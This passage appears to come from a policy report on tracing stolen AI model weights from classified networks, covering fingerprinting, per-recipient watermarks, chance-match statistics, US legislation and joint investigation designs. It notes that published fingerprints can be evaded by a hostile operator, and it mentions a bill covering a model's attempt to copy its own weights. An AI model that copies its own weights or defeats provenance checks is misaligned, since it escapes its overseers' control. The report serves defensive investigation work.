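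Examiners can also look for changes made after delivery by subtracting the developer's original weights from the found ones. If the agency tuned its copy on its own reports and the difference contains the same changes, the file very probably came from a system that held the tuned version. The thief may also have tuned the model, in which case examiners would have to separate the agency's changes from the thief's. This work belongs on a classified network because the changes may carry secrets.

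Staeves and colleagues are more pessimistic about examining models. They say that determining whether a model is stolen needs new analysis techniques, and they suggest that investigators should often examine the model itself only as a last resort, after ordinary records such as version histories and audit results. This makes sense inside the agency, where such records exist. When the only evidence is a drive found abroad, there may be no records, and comparing weights is one of the better-tested methods available.

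### Questioning a service

A foreign company running a stolen model is unlikely to hand over its files, so investigators may have only the model's answers to work from. Such answers have been enough evidence in at least one public case. In 2024, outsiders queried a model called Llama3-V and showed that it derived, without credit, from another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Llama3-V's developers withdrew it.

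A developer can prepare for this by planting fingerprints, which means tuning the model to give a particular, unusual answer to a secret prompt. The prompt can be a string of nonsense or an ordinary question. In one example from *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), the marked model answers "Deutsch" when asked for Germany's official language. An unrelated model might occasionally give the same answer, so one match is weak evidence, but a developer can plant a thousand such pairs.

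Planted prompts vary greatly in how well they survive tuning. According to *DNF* (2026), two further rounds of tuning on 5,000 examples each erased all the fingerprints of a scheme that used natural-sounding prompts, while those of a scheme that used rare strings of characters still worked every time. Blending the marked model with another of the same design also removed most of the first scheme's fingerprints once the two models contributed about equally.

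Later methods look sturdier. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports fingerprints that survived compression and, in most models, further tuning on two datasets. The method in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the fingerprint over the model's choices between possible answers to many questions, with enough spare information for the developer to decode it when tuning has changed some answers. That fingerprint remained readable after blending, while several others did not.

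A fingerprint is less likely to survive a deliberate attempt to defeat it than tuning meant only to improve the model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) found that a hostile operator could evade ten published schemes, most of them completely, while keeping the model useful. A foreign intelligence agency should be able to do the same. Investigators should therefore treat the expected responses to the secret prompts as strong evidence of a copy, but should not conclude from their absence that a suspect service runs a different model.

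*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes another approach, which hides the fingerprint as a statistical pattern in the wording of a model's answers on chosen subjects. No single answer looks odd, but someone who knows the pattern can measure it in a longer text and calculate how unlikely it is to occur by chance. The reported success rates are rough because each is an average of only five attempts. A method that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five about 5% of the time. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

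If the developer planted no identifying marker in the model, investigators can compare the suspect service with a model they control. They send both the same prompts many times and check whether the answers differ by more than chance would produce. A difference is hard to interpret, because hidden instructions, a filter or compression can make the same model answer differently. Some programs recognise models by their style, but Nasery and colleagues point out that these can only choose from a fixed list of models. These programs could not correctly name a government-only version missing from the list.

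Investigators could also mistake a relay for a copy, since a service that secretly forwards its users' requests to Claude would pass every test based on Claude's answers. The developer can check for this by sending the suspect service a secret prompt and searching for it moments later in the developer's own logs and those of cloud providers that sell the model.

The operator of a suspect service can replace the model overnight. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this among the unsolved problems of their field, because investigators cannot reliably prove which version of a model gave a particular answer. Investigators should save every prompt and answer with the time and any version number the service displays. Having a second team repeat the test on the same day would also help.

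### Watermarks that differ by delivery

A fingerprint that is the same in every copy shows whose model it is. To trace a leak to one enclave, the developer needs to put a different watermark in each delivery. This also gives each delivered file its own hash, so investigators could trace an unaltered copy from its hash alone. They need the watermark when someone has changed the file or when they can only query the model.

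One way to trace a suspected copy is to plant a different secret prompt, or trigger, in each copy. *EmbTracker* (2026) does this for organisations that train a shared language model together. If a suspect model appears, the developer tries the trigger from each participant's copy to see which ones work.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of watermarks that differ by recipient. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, meaning they contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each fragment of text to a few of them. The method adds small adjustments to the layers before the router. These have little effect on ordinary text, but a secret trigger at the start of a prompt makes the router choose an expert it would otherwise rarely use.

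The standard version uses 16 triggers, and for each one a copy can favour any of four experts. The 16 choices form one of more than four billion possible codes. The developer trains all 64 adjustments once, which took one to two hours on a single graphics chip for the two models timed. After that, it can assemble a newly marked copy in seconds.

Someone with the files can read the code by running the triggers and observing the router, or by subtracting the original weights from the copy's and calculating which of the 64 adjustments explain the difference. Both methods worked on every copy, even with 10,000 recipients. If the developer can see only a service's text answers, it can ask 128 questions and work out which code would make those answers most likely. This recovered 234 of 240 codes in full.

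Liu and colleagues also changed the marked copies in ways a thief might. The table shows what share of the code's positions they could still read afterward.

| Change to the copy | With the weight files | From answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | At least 98.8% |
| Further tuning | At least 98% | 100% |
| Compression of the marked layers to 4 bits per number | 100% | At least 84.4% |
| Removal of the least-used quarter of experts | 100% | At least 71.1% |

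An agency with 20 marked deliveries may not need the whole code to trace a copy, because only 20 of the four billion possible codes are in use. A thief with several marked copies could average their weights to blur the marks. With 100 recipients and the standard code, Liu and colleagues could still identify every contributor when up to 20 copies were averaged.

These results come from models of up to about 30 billion parameters, and frontier models may be many times larger. Liu and colleagues report no false positives, but they describe checking only the unmarked originals of their five models, which is not enough to show that errors are rare. Marked copies also lost some accuracy, keeping 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on average, and one model's score on a programming test fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. An agency that had spent months approving the original might refuse the marked version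 or want to retest it.

In a paper mainly about how thieves could compress stolen weights, Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that records when and where a copy was made. They hid a 128-bit message, long enough to give the exact time and the data centre or server, by slightly adjusting randomly chosen weights in one layer, which took a tenth of a second. They designed the adjustments to interfere as little as possible with later training, and they recovered the message without error after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens.

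The watermark tests did not cover deliberate removal or compression. This is a serious gap, because the thief in the paper's own scenario compresses the model and then repairs it with further training. In one experiment, the repair training took a billion tokens, about 800 times the amount in the watermark test.

The method is fast enough for a cloud host to add a new message to each server's copy, as long as it records the new hash each time. A code the developer adds before delivery is the same on every server and backup.

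If every delivery carries a watermark and the found file has none, either someone removed the watermark or the file came from the developer's own systems.

Developers have traced leaks to recipients before. Mistral attributed the Miqu leak to an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early-access customer. Its chief executive said the leaked file was watermarked, but it is not clear whether Mistral used the watermark to find the customer. It is not public whether any developer marks the copies it sends to classified networks.

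### The odds of a chance match

Suppose a developer planted 100 secret prompts in one copy, and an unrelated model gives the expected answer to any one of them 1% of the time. The unrelated model would match one prompt on average. The probability that it matches 10 or more is the sum, for k from 10 to 100, of C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 100. This comes to about 7.6 in 100 million.

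If the developer marked 20 deliveries, each with its own 100 prompts, the unrelated model has 20 chances to match by accident. The probability that it reaches 10 matches for at least one delivery is at most 20 times the probability for a single delivery, or about 1.5 in a million. Testing 1,000 suspect services would raise this upper limit to 1.5 in 1,000, so investigators should report how many services they tested as well as the one that matched.

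A threshold of 10 also allows for damage to the marks. If a thief's tuning left only 20% of the planted answers working, a real copy would still reach 10 matches more than 99% of the time, but if it left 10%, the copy would do so only about 55% of the time. This is why *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* favours planting more prompts, which improves the balance between false alarms and missed copies.

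The calculation assumes that the matches are independent, meaning that an unrelated model that matches one prompt is no more likely to match another. If the 100 prompts were instead ten groups, each with ten near-identical questions that share an answer, a model that matched one question in a group would match all ten. Each group would have a 1% chance of matching, so the probability that at least one group matches would be 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. The number of prompts and the average number of matches would be the same, but a false match would be about a million times more likely.

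Models from different companies can also respond in similar ways because they learn from much of the same text. The calculation would be unreliable, too, if the list of prompts had leaked or a rival had trained on the marked model's answers. The 1% figure is an estimate. If the true rate were 5%, an unrelated model would reach 10 matches for a given delivery about 3% of the time, and with 20 deliveries the upper limit on the chance of it matching at least one would exceed 50%. The developer should measure the rate on many unrelated models before any leak, and set the threshold before seeing the suspected copy's answers.

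Even if every assumption holds, 1.5 in a million is the chance that an unrelated model would match, not the chance that the suspect is innocent. The service could be relaying requests to a marked copy that someone else legitimately holds.

### From the copy to the person

Suppose the watermark in a seized file matches the copy that a developer sent to one agency in June. The file could have come from the enclave's storage, a backup tape, the cloud host's test system or the drive that carried the model to the data centre. These copies are identical, so examining the file can't show which one it came from. Investigators have to check the delivery records and storage logs. Even when those show where the file was taken from, several people may have had access to that place, and the watermark can't show which of them took it.

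These methods also need a suspected copy to test, and investigators will not have one if a foreign intelligence agency keeps the stolen model on a private network. The fact that nobody has seen a copy is therefore only weak evidence that the weights did not leak.

When there is a suspected copy to test, the developer usually chooses the secret prompts, keeps the list of codes and runs the test, although it has an interest in the result. With the method of Liu and colleagues, a developer could produce a copy with any recipient's code in seconds, so a matching code proves little unless investigators know who found the file and who has held it since. *iSeal* (2025) addresses a related danger, false claims to own a model, with a fingerprint that is meant to work only for someone with a secret key. This protects against outsiders but not against a dishonest keyholder.

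As a safeguard, the developer can deposit a sealed list of its prompts, codes and thresholds with a neutral party at delivery. If the agency keeps a hash of the list, the developer cannot change it later without being caught. The neutral party can also mix in decoy prompts that the developer never planted, and score the answers without knowing which prompts are real. If the suspect service matches the decoys as often as the real prompts, the matches are not evidence that it runs a copy of the model.

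Each use of a secret prompt makes it less secret. The operator of a suspect service may notice the strange questions and block them, and a court may require prosecutors to show the prompts to the defence. The developer should therefore keep some prompts in reserve. Investigators should also avoid asking the service about the secret material an agency used to tune its copy, because the questions would reveal what the agency knows.

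### What each party can test

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide access into white-box (the model's internals and history), grey-box (the logs and settings around it) and black-box (only questions and answers), which helps to show what each party can contribute. Staeves and colleagues add that model theft involves two models, which investigators should examine separately. This matters because a party may have full access to one and almost none to the other. The table applies both ideas to a leak from a cloud host's classified region before anyone has obtained the suspect's files.

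| Party | Access to the enclave's copy | Access to the suspected copy | What it can establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Weights, its own logs and its own tuning, but not the developer's training records | Black-box | Whether the enclave's file matches the hash recorded at delivery, and which accounts opened it |
| Cloud host | Grey-box, through its own logs | Black-box | Which account or operator copied a disk |
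| Prime contractor | Grey-box, through accounts and requests | Black-box | Which people and programs could reach the model |
| Developer | Often none, but white-box access to its own original | Black-box, with the secret prompts | Whether the service runs its model, and perhaps which delivery it came from |
| FBI and counterintelligence | Whatever the agency provides or the law allows | Black-box until they obtain the files | Who operates the service, and who has held any seized file |

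If the FBI seizes the suspect's files, it will have the weights but not the developer's original or the list of codes, so it may be unable to read the watermark. The agency that runs the classified network has the same problem with the copy in its own enclave. The developer can solve this by sending cleared examiners the codes and a program that reads the watermark.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an example in which a financial assistant steered clients towards a fraudulent product. They rate the findings of the model's provider as high confidence, those of the firm using it as medium and those of an outside regulator as low, in line with how much access each has. They present their framework as a starting point and have not tested it on a range of real investigations. The ranking is only partly right for a weight leak, because a developer that can only question a service may get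 stronger evidence of which model it runs from 100 planted prompts than the agency can get from months of incomplete logs.

The firm in their example also grades each claim in its report separately, and a leak inquiry should do the same. In the June example, a seized file with the agency's code and a clean chain of custody would justify high confidence about the model and the delivery, but almost none about which employee, at the agency or the host, copied the file.

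## Ways to organise a joint investigation

Investigators need to combine evidence from the agency, the host and the developer to grade their claims fairly, and someone has to lead that work. Recent US laws and presidential orders on AI security do not designate an investigator for stolen weights, and the bills before Congress focus on reporting. Responsibility therefore falls to the agencies that already have authority to respond to incidents on the network.

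### Laws, orders and bills on stolen weights

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, the annual US defence law, contains three relevant sections. Section 1512 requires the Secretary of Defense to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity that addresses a list of threats, including data leakage and "model extraction" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). Researchers often use "model extraction" to mean distillation, which is training another model on the original's outputs, so the list does not clearly cover an administrator who copies the weight files.

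Section 1513 fits a weight leak better. It requires a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) shows that its definition of that AI includes model weights. The framework must cover theft, insider threats and incident reporting. The department must then impose it on companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI, so it should bind cloud hosts as well as developers. This may take a long time. The framework must extend the department's programme for checking contractors' cybersecurity, which began in the 2020 NDAA and took years to finalise, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell.

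Section 6601 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the NSA's director to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states, including how to detect an attack and recover from it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the director may work with companies that volunteer. The section adds no power to investigate thefts.

Executive Order 14306, from June 2025, directed the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to bring AI vulnerabilities and compromises into their existing processes for tracking, responding to and reporting incidents. The theft of a model arguably counts as a compromise, but relying on existing processes leaves the agency that owns the network in charge.

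President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order mentions protection against insiders but does not cover what happens if a copy disappears. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which is a different crime from stealing AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. If they do take part, investigators may have one more place to search for a leak.

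The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) comes closest to addressing the question. It defines "AI incident response" to include "data loss or spillage of AI systems", but its public text never uses the term again. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which could assign the work.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require developers to report the theft of weights to the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovering it. The requirement also covers credible evidence of an attempt, including an attempt by a model to copy its own weights. The department would pass reports to six named recipients, including Cyber Command and the NSA's AI Security Center. The FBI is not on the list, but the defense secretary could add it.

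If the department discovered the leak, S. 4656 would require it to tell the armed services committees within seven days, but would not require it to tell the developer. A cloud host might not have to report the leak, because the bill applies to entities that develop or provide a frontier model.

In October, Gillibrand and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a second bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the department who has access to their weights and recertify this information at least every 90 days. This would give investigators a fairly recent list of people to check on the developer's side.

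The 2027 NDAA could add a programme for reporting AI incidents. The House Armed Services Committee's draft included a programme to "report, track, analyze, and remediate" them. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* describes it as covering everything from development to operation. Analysing an incident could include investigating it, but the law-firm alert *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls many of the details vague. By October, the full House had passed its bill and the Senate committee had its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). As of mid-November, the two chambers had not agreed on a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

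| Measure | Status | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14306 | Signed June 2025 | AI compromises in incident handling by 1 November 2025 |
| 2026 NDAA, section 1512 | Law since 18 December 2025 | Policy by 16 June 2026; report to Congress by 31 August 2026 |
| 2026 NDAA, section 1513 | Law since 18 December 2025 | None for the framework or contract rules; progress update by 16 June 2026 |
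| 2026 NDAA, section 6601 | Law since 18 December 2025 | None for the guidance |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Voluntary scheme by 1 August 2026 |
| NSPM-11 | Signed 5 June 2026 | Classified annex by 3 September 2026; partnerships with companies by 3 October 2026 |
| S. 4656 | Introduced 2 June 2026 and referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee | If enacted, reporting clauses in existing contracts within 90 days |
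| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Proposed in the Senate, October 2026 | If enacted, regulations within 180 days |
| 2027 NDAA | Final text not agreed by 17 November 2026 | None yet |

The deadline has passed, but the department may not have met it. Section 1512 does not require the department to publish its policy, so a developer should ask its contracting officer for the current version.

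### The one-terabyte case

An agency could organise the inquiry in at least four ways, all of which build on existing powers and institutions. The earlier example of an insider copying a one-terabyte model shows how they would differ.

Suppose the insider copied the weights on a Saturday night, from an enclave in a cloud host's Secret region to a workstation and then to a portable drive. On Monday morning the agency's defenders notice that one account read the whole file. Nobody can find a work order, and the drive is missing.

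### The agency and the FBI lead

If the parties have agreed nothing in advance, the agency and the FBI will probably run the inquiry and treat the developer as an outside witness. This is the quickest way to start because nobody has to wait for a clearance, and few people know about the suspicion. By Monday afternoon the defenders can check the door records, tell the host to preserve its logs, and ask the FBI whether to suspend the account.

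The developer's absence matters more once investigators interpret the evidence. Suppose the FBI finds a drive three weeks later, and the file on it is 500 gigabytes because the thief compressed it, so its hash matches nothing on record. Examiners can compare the file with the enclave's copy and probably establish that it is the same model. But if the workstation did not record the drive's serial number, the file might have come from one of the developer's other copies, and investigators would need the developer's list of those. The developer also cannot correct mistakes in analysis it does not see.

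Independence is the main weakness, since the FBI and an inspector general, who could check the agency's work, are also part of the government.

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If they are right, that is a reason for the government to lead the search of the developer's network too.

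### A joint team with named developer staff

The agency could instead add two or three of the developer's engineers to a team led by the FBI, naming and clearing them before the model arrives. On Monday, one of them might notice that the account read the weight files one at a time, whereas the model's servers load several at once, and so rule out an ordinary restart within minutes. The engineers could also help the agency's analysts read the watermark from the recovered drive.

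NSPM-11 gives this design some support. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include technical support and help with vetting staff. It also called for a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Both measures have wider purposes than leak inquiries, but they could help supply the cleared people a joint team needs.

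If the engineers do not already have clearances, the team will arrive too late to help with the first searches. The engineers would also be in an awkward position with their employer, because they would know that a copy was missing while their colleagues protecting the other copies did not. The agency and the developer could each limit the other's attempts to shift blame, but both might benefit from blaming the cloud host. A government examiner independent of both should therefore handle the host's logs.

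### A neutral technical body

A government centre or laboratory could examine the files while the FBI investigates the people. The centre or laboratory would receive an image of the recovered drive, the enclave's copy and the developer's watermark codes, and report which delivery the file matches. The examiners would not need to know the suspect's name. Reading a terabyte to compute its hash takes about 33 minutes at 500 megabytes per second, but moving the drives to an approved building and getting the examiners admitted to the programme would probably take days.

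The NSA's AI Security Center is one candidate. Congress wrote it into law in the 2025 NDAA, according to Lawfare, and it can draw on cleared staff. But the NSA belongs to the Defense Department and runs its own classified systems. It would be reasonably neutral about a leak from Los Alamos, less so about one from a military enclave, and not neutral about one from its own network.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is more independent because it has had less to do with classified networks. The institute also knows some of the models, because earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI set out how it could get access to major new ones. But it has no authority over national security systems, and its examiners would need clearances and a secure place to work.

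A national laboratory already has cleared experts and classified computers. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the Venado supercomputer, so Oak Ridge or Pacific Northwest would be a better choice to investigate a leak from it, although the Energy Department oversees all five laboratories.

Whichever body investigates can examine only what the other parties hand over. If the agency omits a backup from the evidence, the investigators may never find out.

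### A cleared independent examiner

The agency and the developer could jointly appoint a private forensic firm. In the one-terabyte case, the firm would search the enclave's logs and the developer's network by the same standard, then give both parties the same conclusions, in as much detail as each is cleared to see. The FBI could also search both, but a developer that suspects a government cover-up may trust a private firm more.

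The outside reviews of the Hugging Face attack show that an outside firm can investigate a company's own systems. To work on a classified network, the firm needs a facility clearance, cleared staff and the agency's permission. An agency that wants this option should sign a standing contract with a firm before any leak.

AI companies will soon have more experience with outside examiners. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three other companies have committed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. The commitment is part of a White House accord that Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as voluntary. Auditing a model's safety is different work from investigating a theft, but an auditor with a facility clearance could do both.

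The examiner's independence depends on who pays. *AI Security Priorities* calls for outside assessment of AI companies, and several of its authors are from Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to frontier developers. They disclosed that their recommendations could expand Irregular's market. A firm like that may hope for further work from the developer it is investigating, so the agency and the developer should share the cost, and neither should be able to dismiss the examiner without the other's agreement.

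### Which design to choose

| Design | Access | Speed | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and FBI lead | Immediate on the agency's side; the developer's records on request or by legal process | Hours | Weak where the agency is at fault | Strongest |
| Joint team | The same, plus the developer's knowledge of the model | Hours if the engineers already have clearances; otherwise months | Two interested parties check each other | Weaker, because the developer's staff know |
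| Neutral technical body | Only what the parties hand over | Days | Good if the body has no copy of the model | Strong, because it need not know the suspect |
| Independent examiner | Both networks, if their owners agree | Days with a standing contract; otherwise months | Best, if neither side controls the payment | Depends on the firm's own security |

The designs suit different stages. The agency and the FBI should lead in the first days, when logs are expiring and the suspect may still have access. Two cleared engineers from the developer would make that work more accurate without slowing it much. An outside body is worth the delay if the evidence does not show which network the file leaked from, because the agency and the developer then have the strongest reasons to blame each other.

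### What to agree before delivery

All four designs work better if the parties agree on terms before the model arrives. *AI Security Priorities*, which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, ranks incident response frameworks and playbooks third among its most cost-effective measures. The agreement should bind the agency, the host, any prime contractor and the developer, and each contract should contain matching terms.

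The parties to a joint investigation should also set their own rules for sharing evidence. Congress let the 2015 law on voluntary sharing of cyber threat information between companies and the government expire on 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Lawmakers were still considering a renewal in April, so the parties should check whether the law's protections are in force.

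The first term is a trigger that leaves little room for argument. For a one-terabyte model, it could be any account reading more than 100 gigabytes of the weight files in a day, unless someone can produce a work order for it within four hours. A missing disk, a credible sighting of the model outside the network, or any unexplained read of an adapter should also count. Adapters need their own trigger because they are too small for a volume limit to catch.

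The trigger should have two stages. First, everyone who holds logs immediately stops deleting them. The agency then tells the developer's named contact within 72 hours, the same limit the Senate bills would set for companies. The FBI could delay this notice in writing, but the delay should lapse after 30 days unless a senior official renews it.

Two years seems a reasonable minimum for keeping logs, since the CIA took almost a year to learn of the Vault 7 theft. Storage would cost little if the rule covers only access to the weights, since a log with 1,000 entries a day at 500 bytes each would use about 365 megabytes over two years. S. 4656 would require logs good enough to support an investigation, but only for military uses of AI that the department designates as high-consequence.

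Someone who does not run the enclave, such as the inspector general, should keep a second copy of the logs. The agency could also send the developer a hash of each day's log, so that any later change can be detected. If the agency adds a secret random number to each log before hashing it, nobody can work out the contents by guessing, and the developer learns nothing about the network. Security officers would have to approve sending the hashes out.

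The developer also needs a summary that it can read without a clearance. The parties could agree in advance that the summary will state the model version, the likely dates, whether a copy left the network and by what kind of route, and how confident the investigators are. Intelligence reports similarly use a tear line, below which the author puts a version that a wider audience may read. The agreement could tie compensation to the summary's findings, so that a court would not have to examine secret logs.

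The developer could encrypt the sealed list of secret prompts and split the key between itself, the agency and a neutral body. Any two of them could open the list together, so the investigation could continue if the developer refused to help.

Dividing 100 prompts into four batches of 25 would keep some in reserve for later tests, but each batch would be less likely to detect a heavily altered copy. On the earlier assumptions, an unrelated model has about a 4.5 in a million chance of matching at least five of 25. A real copy would reach five matches more than 99.9% of the time if half the planted answers still work, but only about 58% of the time if a fifth of them do. Investigators may therefore need to open more than one batch, and the parties should set the threshold for combined batches in advance.

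Finally, the parties should practise. The agency could put a one-terabyte file of random numbers in the enclave, labelled like a model, and have an authorised tester copy it on an unannounced date. The exercise would show how long the alarm took to go off, whether the host could find the right log and whether anyone could reach the developer's contact at a weekend. The possible activities that NSPM-11 lists for partnerships with companies include joint exercises in which testers play the attacker.

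### Objections to involving the developer

The developer's engineers can work on copied logs on a separate machine for the length of the inquiry, so they do not need administrator rights on the government network. Granting those rights would give more people access to a network that may already have lost a model through an insider. If 20 administrators can reach the weights, three engineers with the same rights would increase the number of possible thieves by 15%. The developer already has the original weights, so the greater risk is that its engineers see the agency's prompts or tuning data, and the agency can remove most of that from the copies.

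Letting the developer read copied logs should also be compatible with NSPM-11. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military or intelligence AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency lawyer could cite this to refuse the developer a login, but an engineer reading copied logs cannot affect the running model.

A more serious objection to including the developer is that it is a suspect with a commercial interest in the result. Air accident investigators have the same problem with aircraft makers. The National Transportation Safety Board admits manufacturers as parties to its investigations because it needs their engineers, but it bars their lawyers and decides the probable cause itself. It can also remove a party, as it did in April 2018 when Tesla released information the board had not yet checked about a fatal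 crash in California, though Tesla said it had withdrawn voluntarily. A leak inquiry could adopt the same rules, but it should also exclude the developer's staff from the search of the developer's own network.

The government may not want to work with a particular developer. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets agencies make exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. An agency that found a leak of a retired Claude model could consider such an exception if the memorandum prevented it from working with Anthropic.

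Involving the developer could also warn the suspect. Disguising a request as a routine inventory can reduce this risk, and the disguise is more convincing if the agency already asks every developer for an updated list of hashes each quarter. The agreement should name at least two contacts so that the FBI can avoid one who is close to the suspect. If neither is safe, the FBI should be able to leave the developer out for a while, even if this makes the analysis less accurate.
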